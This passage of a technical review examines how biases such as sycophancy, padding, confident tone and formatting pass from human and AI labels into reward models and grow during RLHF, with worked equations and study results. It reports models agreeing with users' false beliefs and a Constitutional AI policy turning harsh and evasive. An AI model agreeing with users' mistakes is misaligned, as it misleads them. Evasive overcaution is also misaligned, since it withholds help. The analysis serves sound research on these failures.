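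The researchers then tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained it on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, so its behaviour can't be attributed to human raters alone. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The model scored a response that argued for the misconception, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation.

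The preference model chose the sycophantic response over the bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was uneven, because the sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 samples, as scored by a similar preference model, and the bare correction gave no details. The result could reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred it, but it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time for the most convincing misconceptions.

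Crowdworkers without internet access compared the sycophantic responses with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the responses weren't flattering them. Well-written arguments for false claims sometimes persuaded them, which could affect labels even if raters didn't like flattery.

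Using the preference model to select answers had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model, the answers became less likely to follow a user's hint about a factual question or to repeat a user's wrong attribution of a poem. But the same preference model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers first added a request for truthful answers to the conversation. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' misattributions and to give feedback that followed their stated opinion of a text. Some sycophancy was already present when that training began, so the preference model wasn't its only source.

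People split roughly evenly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which is compatible with the small preference for agreement in Anthropic's data. With 85 usable pairs, the standard error is over 5 points, so the test could easily miss a 6-point lean. The AI judges preferred agreement 75–85% of the time, which is well outside this range. They lean the same way as Anthropic's labels, but much more strongly.

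### Length in older and newer judges

Length bias was one of the first faults researchers noticed in AI judges. Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers that a small model wrote to three creative-writing prompts. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. But the answers differed in more than length, and Saito and colleagues accept that the longer ones may have been better.

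The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the habit from data like their human labels, which also favoured longer responses. Yet the people who judged the counterfactual pairs mostly chose the shorter version. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the longer response in an ordinary pair often says more, while much of the extra length in a counterfactual pair is padding. A grader that learned "longer is better" from ordinary pairs would apply the rule to padding too. Human ratings could therefore be the source of a bias that human raters would reject if they saw the same padded answers.

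Saito and colleagues describe an early test in which other researchers lengthened a list by repeating its items, then asked whether AI judges preferred the result. The padding worked on the weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1, over 90% of the time, but on GPT-4 less than 10% of the time. So GPT-4 could recognise crude repetition and still favour longer answers in ordinary pairs.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They added a fixed, harmless string of padding to responses from LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. Their measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, to roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax M2 series. The judges differ in developer as well as ability, and Yang and colleagues describe the link between ability and bias as an association, not a mechanism. A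 fixed string is also easy to spot, whereas a policy in training would more likely learn padding that looks relevant.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of biases with JudgeBiasBench. They took pairs of responses that people had labelled and had a language model remove a feature, such as flattery, from the better response and add it to the worse one. They then reported how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table gives results for four of their twelve biases, for five AI judges and a Skywork reward model that Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested.

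| Grader | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 17.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 14.8% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 21.6% |

The stronger judges changed far fewer verdicts, but length still affected o4-mini about as much as it affected some reward models. Formatting was the Skywork model's main weakness, and it was also the feature on which reward models and people agreed most closely. A preference that people share can therefore still lead a grader to choose a worse answer.

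Some verdicts may change by chance rather than bias, because rewriting both responses can tip a close decision either way. Across all twelve biases, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong ones became right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. The percentages in the table therefore probably overstate Claude's bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained 118, and its accuracy fell by about 22 points.

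A difference in test design could explain why the figures for sycophancy are low in JudgeBiasBench but 75–85% in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a judge in both studies. Flattery has to outweigh a real difference in quality to change a verdict in JudgeBiasBench, but only has to break a near-tie in the counterfactual pairs used by *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. A judge could easily resist flattery in the harder case and still favor it when the responses are otherwise equal. Since pairs in RLAIF are often close, the counterfactual figures are probably the better guide to its labels.

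JudgeBiasBench can't show whether judges are more biased than people, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, not human raters, checked that the better response was still better after the rewriting. Human raters might have changed some of their choices too.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three AI judges and 151 people rated how verbose the responses of 25 models were. The judges' average rating of each model correlated with its average word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people. Contreras treats this as an instance of verbosity bias, but the study did not measure whether AI judges inherit that bias from human raters.

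That reading goes too far. The raters rated how verbose a response was, not whether they liked it, and a judge that equates length with verbosity might well mark long answers down. The human ratings were also much noisier, because people rated only 300 of the 2,500 responses. Their reliability was 0.31. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives about 0.79, the correlation expected from error-free ratings. This correction removes most of the gap between judges and people.

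### Which biases graders share with people

Structure is the only one of the five features that graders and people clearly both prefer. Both chose the structured version in about nine out of ten pairs. Human raters are a plausible source of this preference, though the reward models' training labels came mostly from ArmoRM. Replacing AI labels with human ones would do little to reduce the preference.

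Sycophancy is the bias that AI feedback seems most likely to amplify. Human labels show a modest preference for agreement, and the AI judges chose the agreeable version much more often than people did on the same pairs. The reward models did not, so not all graders amplify this preference.

On length and vagueness, the reward models' preferences ran opposite to people's. People usually chose the shorter version, while the reward models more often chose the longer one. The reward models also favoured vague answers that people rejected. The evidence on vagueness is weaker because the people were three of the study's authors, who had chosen questions where preferring a vague answer would be a clear flaw. Judges also differ from one another on length, and one in *Judging the Judges* favoured concise answers.

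People rejected jargon in about four pairs out of five, while the reward models showed almost no preference either way. Unlike in the earlier cases, the models failed to learn a human dislike rather than exaggerating a human preference. Training a policy on their scores would do little to discourage technical language that its readers don't want.

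## How a small bias in the labels grows during training

Surveys of AI feedback often describe its main weakness with a simple model of error. People make random mistakes, which cancel out over many labels, while an AI grader makes the same mistake every time. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the two kinds of feedback as

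R_human = R* + ε

R_AI = R* + δ

where R* is a response's true quality. The term ε is random error that averages zero, and δ is a fixed error, such as extra credit for length or a confident tone. Averaging N human ratings divides the typical size of the random error by √N, but averaging N AI ratings leaves δ unchanged. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) draws the same contrast in words. The rule of thumb from Lambert, that human data are high-noise and synthetic data high-bias, is a looser version of it. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of Lambert's chapter on the subject, adds that AI feedback is prone to "systematic second-order effects". Growth during training would be one of these.

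### What the noise-and-bias model explains

The model fits some of what happens when developers buy more labels. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models on either human or synthetic preference data and had an AI judge compare their answers with reference answers. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. More data then added little, and it made one model worse at helpfulness. With the best human data on helpfulness, the models stayed near their starting level at budgets up to $1,000, but at $13,000 two of the three beat the best synthetic result.

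A fixed error would produce a plateau like this, because extra labels can't remove it. A lack of variety would also cause one, and Banerjee and colleagues lean towards that explanation, since one small model wrote all the synthetic conversations and a single model labelled them. On summaries, human data didn't catch up even at $13,000. The 10,000 human labels may still have been too noisy, or they may have had a consistent fault.

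AI labels also contain random error, which the second equation leaves out, since repeated verdicts on the same pair sometimes differ.

A more serious problem with the first equation is that human errors don't average zero. Raters chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones in the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, and Anthropic's raters modestly favoured responses that matched the user's views. Preferences that many raters share don't average out. Disagreement between raters isn't all noise either. Two of the Banerjee paper's authors compared the same 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on only 60% of them, which could reflect careless errors or two stable but different tastes.

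A more accurate model gives both sources both kinds of error:

feedback = R* + δ + ε

Human and AI feedback then differ in the size of each term, and part of an AI labeler's δ may have come from people.

Research on inferring goals from people's actions shows that mistaking bias for noise can lead to large errors. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a robot that treated systematic human errors as noise sometimes inferred a reward so poor that it would have done better to keep its initial guess. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a model of human behaviour can be close to the truth and still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Both papers study people's actions, not preference labels, so they don't show how much damage treating bias as noise does in RLHF.

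### How a reward difference changes the policy

Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that a reinforcement learning algorithm can't distinguish R* from δ and so "aggressively maximizes the bias". The first half of this is right, but the second depends on how the bias compares with everything else that affects the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias grows and by how much. They write the quantity that training maximises as

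average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

where the base policy is the model before this training. A larger β makes the penalty lighter and so increases the optimisation pressure, meaning how far training pushes the policy towards high-reward responses. Many papers use β the other way round, as did the RLHF formula given earlier, which multiplied the KL term by β. A penalty weight of 0.1 in that formula is a pressure of 10 in this one. Srivastava and Aggarwal use both conventions in the same survey. From here on, a larger β means more pressure.

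To find the policy that maximises this quantity, suppose training moves a little probability from response B to response A. The average reward rises in proportion to r(A) − r(B). The penalty changes as well, by an amount that depends on how far each response has already moved from its original probability. Shifting more probability stops being worthwhile when the two effects balance, which happens when

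ln[π(A)/π_base(A)] − ln[π(B)/π_base(B)] = β × (r(A) − r(B))

Here π is the trained policy and π_base is the base policy. For this to hold for every pair of responses, the trained policy must be

π(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a weight that rises exponentially with its reward. If A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of 1.2 at β = 1, 2.7 at β = 5 and 7.4 at β = 10.

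DPO builds on the same formula, so omitting the reward model doesn't avoid the effect. The formula assumes exact optimisation and a model flexible enough to represent any policy. Real training only approximates these conditions, and a run that stops early moves the model less far from its starting point.

### A worked example

Suppose the base policy gives an unhedged answer to some question 30% of the time and a hedged answer otherwise. Raters prefer the unhedged answer in 55% of pairs that contain one of each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all unhedged answers share one reward and all hedged answers share another. The reward gap is the average reward of responses with a feature minus the average reward of those without it. Here it is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

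The odds of an unhedged answer start at 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. At β = 5, training multiplies these odds by 2.73 to give 1.17, so 54% of answers are unhedged. At β = 10, it multiplies them by 7.44, and 76% of answers are unhedged.

If an AI labeler replaces the raters and prefers the unhedged answer in 70% of the pairs, the reward gap is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The unhedged share then reaches 97% at β = 5.

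| Pressure (β) | Labels favour unhedged 55 to 45 | Labels favour unhedged 70 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 50% |
| 2 | 39% | 70% |
| 5 | 54% | 97% |
| 10 | 76% | over 99.9% |

In the middle column, the reward model predicts exactly how often raters prefer the unhedged answer, yet at β = 10 the policy leaves out the hedge far more often than a 55% preference would seem to justify. If the base policy had hedged half the time, a pressure of 1 would have brought the unhedged share to 55%, the same as the raters' preference, and greater pressure would have raised it further.

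The right-hand column combines amplification by the labeler and by training. The labeler turns a 55% preference into a 70% one, and training then raises the 70-to-30 odds to the power of β. At β = 5, the labeler's exaggeration makes the final odds of an unhedged answer about 25 times higher than they would be with the original 55% preference. Hard labels could widen this gap further.

### The covariance result

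The example has only two levels of reward, but Shapira and colleagues prove a result for any rewards and any measurable behaviour. Let g be a measure of the behaviour, such as 1 for an unhedged response and 0 for a hedged one. Then

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance, Cov, is taken over the base policy's own responses. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So training makes a behaviour more common if, among the responses the model already writes, those that show the behaviour tend to have larger exponential weights.

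Under weak pressure, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r). When a response either has the feature or doesn't, this equals

β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

where p is the feature's share under the base policy. In the example with raters, p(1 − p) is 0.21 and the gap is 0.20, so the unhedged share should rise by about 4.2 percentage points for each unit of β. At β = 5 this predicts 51%, close to the exact 54%. For the AI labeler it predicts 119%, which is impossible, so the approximation works only while the product of pressure and gap is small.

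A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that the rate of growth at any pressure equals the covariance between g and r under the policy at that point. In the example, growth is fastest when half the answers are unhedged, at 5 percentage points per unit of β, and slows to about 1 point per unit when the unhedged share reaches 95%. The share therefore follows an S-shaped curve, so a bias in a rare behaviour can look harmless for a while before it grows quickly.

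For a feature that is either present or absent, the exact result takes a two-group form:

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average exponential weight of responses with the feature, and m₀ is the average for those without it. If hedged answers have a reward of 0 and β = 5, then m₀ is 1, m₁ is 2.73 and Z is 1.52. The change is 0.21 × 1.73/1.52, or 0.24, which raises the share from 30% to 54%, as before.

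### From labels to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from the labels. Shapira and colleagues study prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and they divide responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, affect how the two kinds compare. For every mixed pair, the researchers take the probability P that raters would prefer the agreeing response, convert it to log-odds, and average:

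B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)] over mixed pairs

B is the mixed-pair bias statistic. It equals the reward gap if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly. In the hedging example, P is 0.55 for every mixed pair, so B is 0.20.

A kind of response can win most comparisons even when its average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose nine in ten unhedged answers beat hedged ones 60% of the time, but the tenth is an obvious blunder that wins only 1% of the time. Unhedged answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, yet B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because the blunders' log-odds are so far below zero. Unhedged answers therefore have a lower average reward than hedged ones, and very weak pressure would make them less common.

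That prediction fails once β exceeds about 0.1. Stronger pressure removes the blunders and keeps the other unhedged answers, which score higher than the hedged ones. By β = 5, the unhedged share has risen from 30% to 75%. The sign of the average gap is thus reliable only under weak pressure. Developers who want to predict the result of a full training run also need the exponential weights.

The derivation applies whether the labels come from people or from an AI model. Liu, Shi and Sun describe RLAIF as using the probability that an AI model prefers one response to another in place of the probability that a person does. Putting the AI labeler's probabilities into B gives the reward gap that its labels would produce.

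Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why human raters might have a positive B. A rater may find agreement more supportive even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception as the user. Shared misconceptions should have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. The researchers therefore conjecture, but did not test, that using separate raters would produce less sycophantic models. An AI labeler is also usually separate from the user, though it could still judge the same false claim to be true.

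### Selecting the best of several responses

Best-of-N selection can enlarge a bias without any training. For N responses drawn from the base policy, Shapira and colleagues show that

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is a response's reward quantile, the share of the base policy's responses with a reward no higher than its own. The best response has a U of 1 and a middling one has a U of 0.5. Raising U to a higher power gives more weight to the responses at the top.

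Only the ranking matters in this formula. In the limiting case where every unhedged answer outranks every hedged one, the system returns a hedged answer only if all N samples are hedged. If 70% of the base policy's answers are hedged, the unhedged share is

1 − 0.7^N

or 51% at N = 2, 76% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 8. The result is the same whether the reward gap is 0.20 or 0.85. A reward model that has learned the raters' slight preference accurately can therefore shift the output as much as one that exaggerates it.

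In practice, answers also differ in accuracy, detail and other qualities, so the rewards of the two groups overlap. Suppose rewards within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average gap is still 0.20. Best-of-4 then raises the unhedged share from 30% to only about 34%, because the other qualities usually determine which answer scores highest. Training with the KL penalty still raises the share to 54% at β = 5, because the spread is the same in both groups, so it multiplies both average weights by the same factor and cancels out.

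### When the bias doesn't grow

A negative reward gap reverses the effect. If raters preferred hedged answers 55 to 45, perhaps because the question was uncertain, the unhedged share in the example would fall from 30% to 14% at β = 5. InstructGPT's needless hedging could have arisen this way. Accuracy may also outweigh a bias towards confident wording. If the unhedged answer gains 0.2 for its tone but loses 0.3 because it is more often wrong, training makes it rarer. The bias is still in the reward, but it doesn't appear in the policy's answers to that question.

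If a base policy nearly always answers in one way, a small bias in the labels barely changes its answers, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a model so confident of the facts that the user's opinion hardly affects its answer. This protection weakens as the optimization pressure (β) or the reward gap grows. If only 1 answer in 1,000 is unhedged at first, the raters' 55% preference raises the share to 0.3% at β = 5. With the AI labeler's 70% preference, the share reaches about 6% at β = 5 and 83% at β = 10. An actual training run might never reach these levels, since a policy has to produce a rare response before its reward can reinforce it.

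Rare responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction of change as pressure rises. Shapira and colleagues prove this in general. In a variant of the hedging example, every unhedged answer gets a reward of 0.2. Of the hedged answers, 98% get a reward of 0, and the other 2%, which explain exactly what is uncertain and why, get a reward of 2. Unhedged answers still have the higher average, so weak pressure increases their share, to 32% at β = 1. But the exponential weights of the excellent hedged answers grow much faster as β rises, so the unhedged share falls to 24% at β = 2 and below 1% at β = 5. A small pilot run could therefore change the share in the opposite direction from a longer run.

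The link from labels to rewards can also fail if no set of scores fits the raters' choices. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that log-odds add up, so the preferences for X over Y and for Y over Z determine the preference for X over Z. People's choices don't have to follow this rule. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing and two correcting responses in which the labels favour agreement, as measured by B (+0.32), but the best-fitting reward model favours correction, with a gap of −0.07.

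Their paper also shows how close the fit must be to rule this out. Let ε now stand for the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between d and 1 − d. Then

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (d(1 − d))

If the probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, the theorem guarantees a positive gap for a B of 0.20 only when the average error is below 3.2 percentage points. For the AI labeler's B of 0.85, the limit is about 13.6 points. The gap may still be positive when the error is larger. The theory therefore supports firmer predictions about a strong bias in AI labels than about a slight bias in human ones.

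### Reward gaps in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, a collection in which the user adds an opinion to a factual question or challenges the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat, then wrongly guesses that it can. A language model wrote 128 responses to each prompt, 64 when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored every response.

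On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than responses that corrected them. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, corrections had the higher average reward, so the theory predicts that weak optimisation pressure would make a policy less sycophantic on those prompts.

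The researchers acknowledge that the gap may partly reflect style. The instructions for agreeing responses told the model not to admit that the user could be wrong, so those responses probably sounded more confident and encouraging. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Their list of prompts also includes some in which the user suggests the correct answer. If the 30–40% includes these prompts, some of the positive gaps reflect a preference for accuracy rather than sycophancy.

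To test the theory's prediction, the researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different model's responses. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. This matches the theory, but the test is modest because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The prediction could fail only if the reward model's preferences on the first set of responses didn't carry over to the second. Testing the theory's harder claim, that a bias in preference labels produces the gap, would require an experiment that varies the labels.

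The researchers also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found that it was more sycophantic afterwards. They hadn't trained this model on the reward models they measured, so the comparison doesn't show that those gaps caused the increase. The increase is compatible with the finding that most gaps favoured correction, because the overall change depends on the size of the gaps as well as their number. Suppose 35% of prompts have a gap of +0.6, the other 65% have a gap of −0.2, and the base policy agrees with the user half the time on all of them. The average gap is 0.35 × 0.6 − 0.65 × 0.2, or +0.08, so weak pressure would increase sycophancy overall, even though sycophancy would fall on most prompts.

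These experiments used reward models trained on human comparisons, and the researchers deliberately excluded those trained on AI feedback. They derive a penalty on agreement that would stop the growth. They also see their results as support for AI feedback and written rules, which could avoid the biases of human annotators. But AI feedback helps only if the labeler has less of the bias than people do. If AI judges preferred the sycophantic version of every pair with probability 75–85%, their overall rate in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, their labels would produce a reward gap of 1.1 to 1.7. The roughly even split among people in that study would produce almost no gap.

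## What training runs on AI feedback have shown

To test whether a policy amplifies a preference in AI labels, researchers have to train it on those labels and measure the preferred feature in its answers. Few teams have done both. Most have instead compared policies' answers using preference judgments from people or another model.

### Equal preference at Google

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison of human and AI labels. They had PaLM 2 label pairs of responses that people had already labelled, then trained a reward model and a policy on each set of labels. Human evaluators ranked answers from the two policies and from the baseline model that both had started from. For harmlessness, the evaluators judged each response separately.

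| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless responses (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When evaluators compared the two policies directly, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

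Both policies had learned to write longer summaries. The baseline averaged 132 characters, the policy trained on human labels 161, and the policy trained on AI labels 164. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the evaluators' choices,

P(trained policy wins) = σ(a + b × length ratio)

and read off the prediction for a ratio of 1, where both summaries are equally long. On summaries, this removes more than half of each policy's lead over an even split. It may remove too much, since a longer summary can also cover more of the original post.

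The summary lengths are better evidence about bias than the win rates, because the AI and human labels covered the same pairs. Training on AI labels lengthened the summaries about as much as training on human labels did (32 characters versus 29). That doesn't show that PaLM 2 learned to prefer longer summaries from people, because PaLM 2 and the human raters could both have favoured fuller summaries for the same good reason.

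A tie between the policies can't show that the AI labels were free of human bias, because the evaluators may share that bias. Suppose evaluators give an answer 0.2 more reward for leaving out a hedge. If a policy learns from AI labels to drop honest hedges, it gains 0.2, but if it also loses 0.2 because more of its answers are wrong, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 50% win rate against a policy that hedges honestly. The evaluators would also report a tie if both policies had dropped their hedges, or if neither had. Only counting the hedges and checking the answers would distinguish these cases.

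Lee and colleagues read some of the summaries and found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as an age of 20 for a writer who hadn't given one. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post contained no such question. A blind ranking of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference between the policies, but a sample that small would miss a moderate one.

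An AI judge also influenced both policies, because the team chose which version of each to keep by combining a language model's verdicts with its own reading of a dozen examples. If the judge favoured a particular style, it could have made the two policies more alike than their labels alone would have.

Training on AI labels produced a harmless rate 12 points higher than training on human labels, even though the reward model trained on AI labels agreed slightly less often with held-out human labels (69.7% against 72.1%). So a labeler that disagrees with recorded human choices isn't necessarily worse. But a refusal can count as harmless, so the harmless rate doesn't show whether the responses were useful.

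### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found that training on AI feedback could lead people to prefer a policy's answers but judge fewer of them acceptable. The Tencent team had ChatGPT label responses to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, then trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on the labels. Reviewers compared its answers to 240 new prompts with those of the starting model. They also judged whether each answer was satisfactory, which required it to be honest, harmless and helpful.

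Halfway through training, the policy's win ratio against the starting model had risen to 58.1%, but its share of satisfactory answers had fallen from 62.9% to 58.3%. By the late stage, the win ratio had dropped to 54.4% and the satisfactory share to 54.6%, although the reward rose throughout training.

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to ChatGPT's labels, which tended to favour detailed and well-presented answers even when they were wrong. People checked 500 labelled pairs from each main category of prompt. The table shows the accuracy of the labels alongside the results midway through training. Reasoning and summaries share one accuracy figure because the team checked them together with reading comprehension.

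| Kind of prompt | Label accuracy | Satisfactory before | Satisfactory after | Win ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | 95% | 95% | 85.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 60% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Maths | 55.6% | 25% | 25% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning | 56.6% | 40% | 30% | 52.5% |
| Summaries | 56.6% | 80% | 70% | 40.0% |

On multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT's labels were no better than chance. Reviewers still preferred the trained policy's answers on these questions, but found fewer of them satisfactory. The split was larger on classification, where the policy had a win ratio of 57.5% but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 80% to 65%.

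Training taught the policy to add detail, which helped when the detail was correct but also introduced errors. Asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, the starting model and the trained policy both correctly answered $28.75, but the trained policy also showed its working and won the comparison. Asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave only the line. The trained policy added a long commentary that was partly wrong, so its answer failed.

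The fall in satisfaction is less certain than the percentages make it look. It is a drop of 11 answers, from 151 of 240 to 140, and each category has only 20 prompts, so one answer moves a category by 5 points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the fall is about one standard error, and the late-stage fall of 20 answers is nearly two. Standard tests give some evidence of a decline, since the average score on four tests of knowledge, maths and coding dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps. However, poor labels don't always damage the skill they cover. The maths score improved for a time under plain AI labelling, even though the maths labels were barely better than chance.

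When the team instead had ChatGPT check final answers against known solutions, and added training on harmful requests, satisfaction rose to 65.0% and the win ratio was 56.9%. This supports the view that bad labels caused much of the damage, but it doesn't show where ChatGPT's preference for detail came from. The reviewers also preferred detail when they compared answers side by side. Tencent didn't train a policy on human comparisons, and doing so might have produced the same fault.

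How annotators give feedback also matters. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares two methods, rating each response separately and choosing between two responses, and reports that they disagreed in 60% of comparisons for both human and AI annotators. A policy can therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other even if no one made a careless mistake.

### Stock phrases in Constitutional AI

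When Bai and colleagues trained their Constitutional AI policy for too long, it became too harsh towards people who asked harmful questions. It also added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to such prompts. When asked whether white people are superior, it said no clearly, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen.

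This looks like amplification by training, since a kind phrase that suits a few conversations came to appear in most. But the team reports this as an observation and gives no count of the phrase before and after training.

The origin of the phrase is also unclear. In the version without written reasoning, the labeler was a pretrained model that had not gone through RLHF, so human ratings of the labeler can't explain it. But one of the labeler's written principles was to prefer the response of a "polite and friendly person". The reward model was trained on about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness, and the starting policy had been fine-tuned on answers that an RLHF-trained assistant had revised. Any of these could have introduced the reassuring tone. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, which suggests that the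 instructions contributed at least to the harshness.

Crowdworkers judged the policy less harmful than one trained only on human labels, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels' source. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project in which workers looked only for the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasion. For the new comparison, Anthropic told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The human-labelled policy was therefore trained on labels collected under one set of instructions and evaluated under another. If Anthropic had collected new human labels under the new instructions, the gap might have been smaller.

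The same experiment may contain a human bias that grew in training. The harmlessness score of the policy trained on human labels fell in the later stages. Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy was becoming increasingly evasive, which the new instructions penalised. If they are right, training kept amplifying the raters' earlier preference for evasive answers after Anthropic had decided that evasiveness was a fault. The growth in evasiveness is an inference, because the score measures harmlessness as the workers judged it.

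### Gains that come from a stronger grader

A policy can improve under AI feedback because the feedback comes from a better model than the one that wrote its first training examples. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the improvement this explains. A common recipe at the time was to fine-tune a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then train it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The researchers compared this with fine-tuning the same base model on GPT-4's answers, without preference training.

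The experiments compared two training recipes on the same prompts. The first fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used the other 90% to train it on GPT-4's preferences with DPO. The second only fine-tuned the model on GPT-4's answers. For most base models, the feedback stage in the first recipe raised the win rate by more than 10 points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But the second recipe did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preferences, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

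Sharma, Keh and colleagues attribute this partly to what the policy can write. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's typical answer ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own answers improved the student, but it still did worse than imitating the teacher, because the student rarely produced answers good enough to reinforce. For the same reason, preference training has little chance to reinforce a phrase that a labeler likes if the policy almost never writes it, whereas imitation can teach the phrase directly.

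A model trained with RLAIF may pick up GPT-4's habits from example answers rather than from GPT-4's preference labels. In the experiments on preference leakage, example answers passed on more of a judge's preferences than labels did. A study of inherited bias therefore has to hold the example answers fixed and vary only the labels.

The model that gave the preferences also judged the final policies, using the same prompt. The researchers chose this setup to give AI feedback its best chance, which makes the result more striking. It also limits the evaluation, because the win rates measure only how often GPT-4 or Claude prefers each policy's outputs.

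AI feedback can help without a stronger labeler, though. In one of Google's runs, the labeler and the starting policy were the same model, and people preferred the trained policy's dialogue 66% of the time. In another, training with a labeler the same size as the policy produced summaries that people preferred 68% of the time, or 59% after the adjustment for length. These runs used human evaluators and a different training algorithm, so they don't contradict the finding about GPT-4, but they do show that it doesn't always hold.

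### Repeated rounds

Bias could compound if a model grades its own answers, trains on the grades, and then grades the next set. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran this loop at Meta with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. A model had written the example grades, but the team kept only those whose order matched human rankings, so Llama 2 had learned some human preferences before it began grading itself.

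In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. The first model in the table had only the initial fine-tuning, the second also had one round of self-grading, and the third had two.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
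| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
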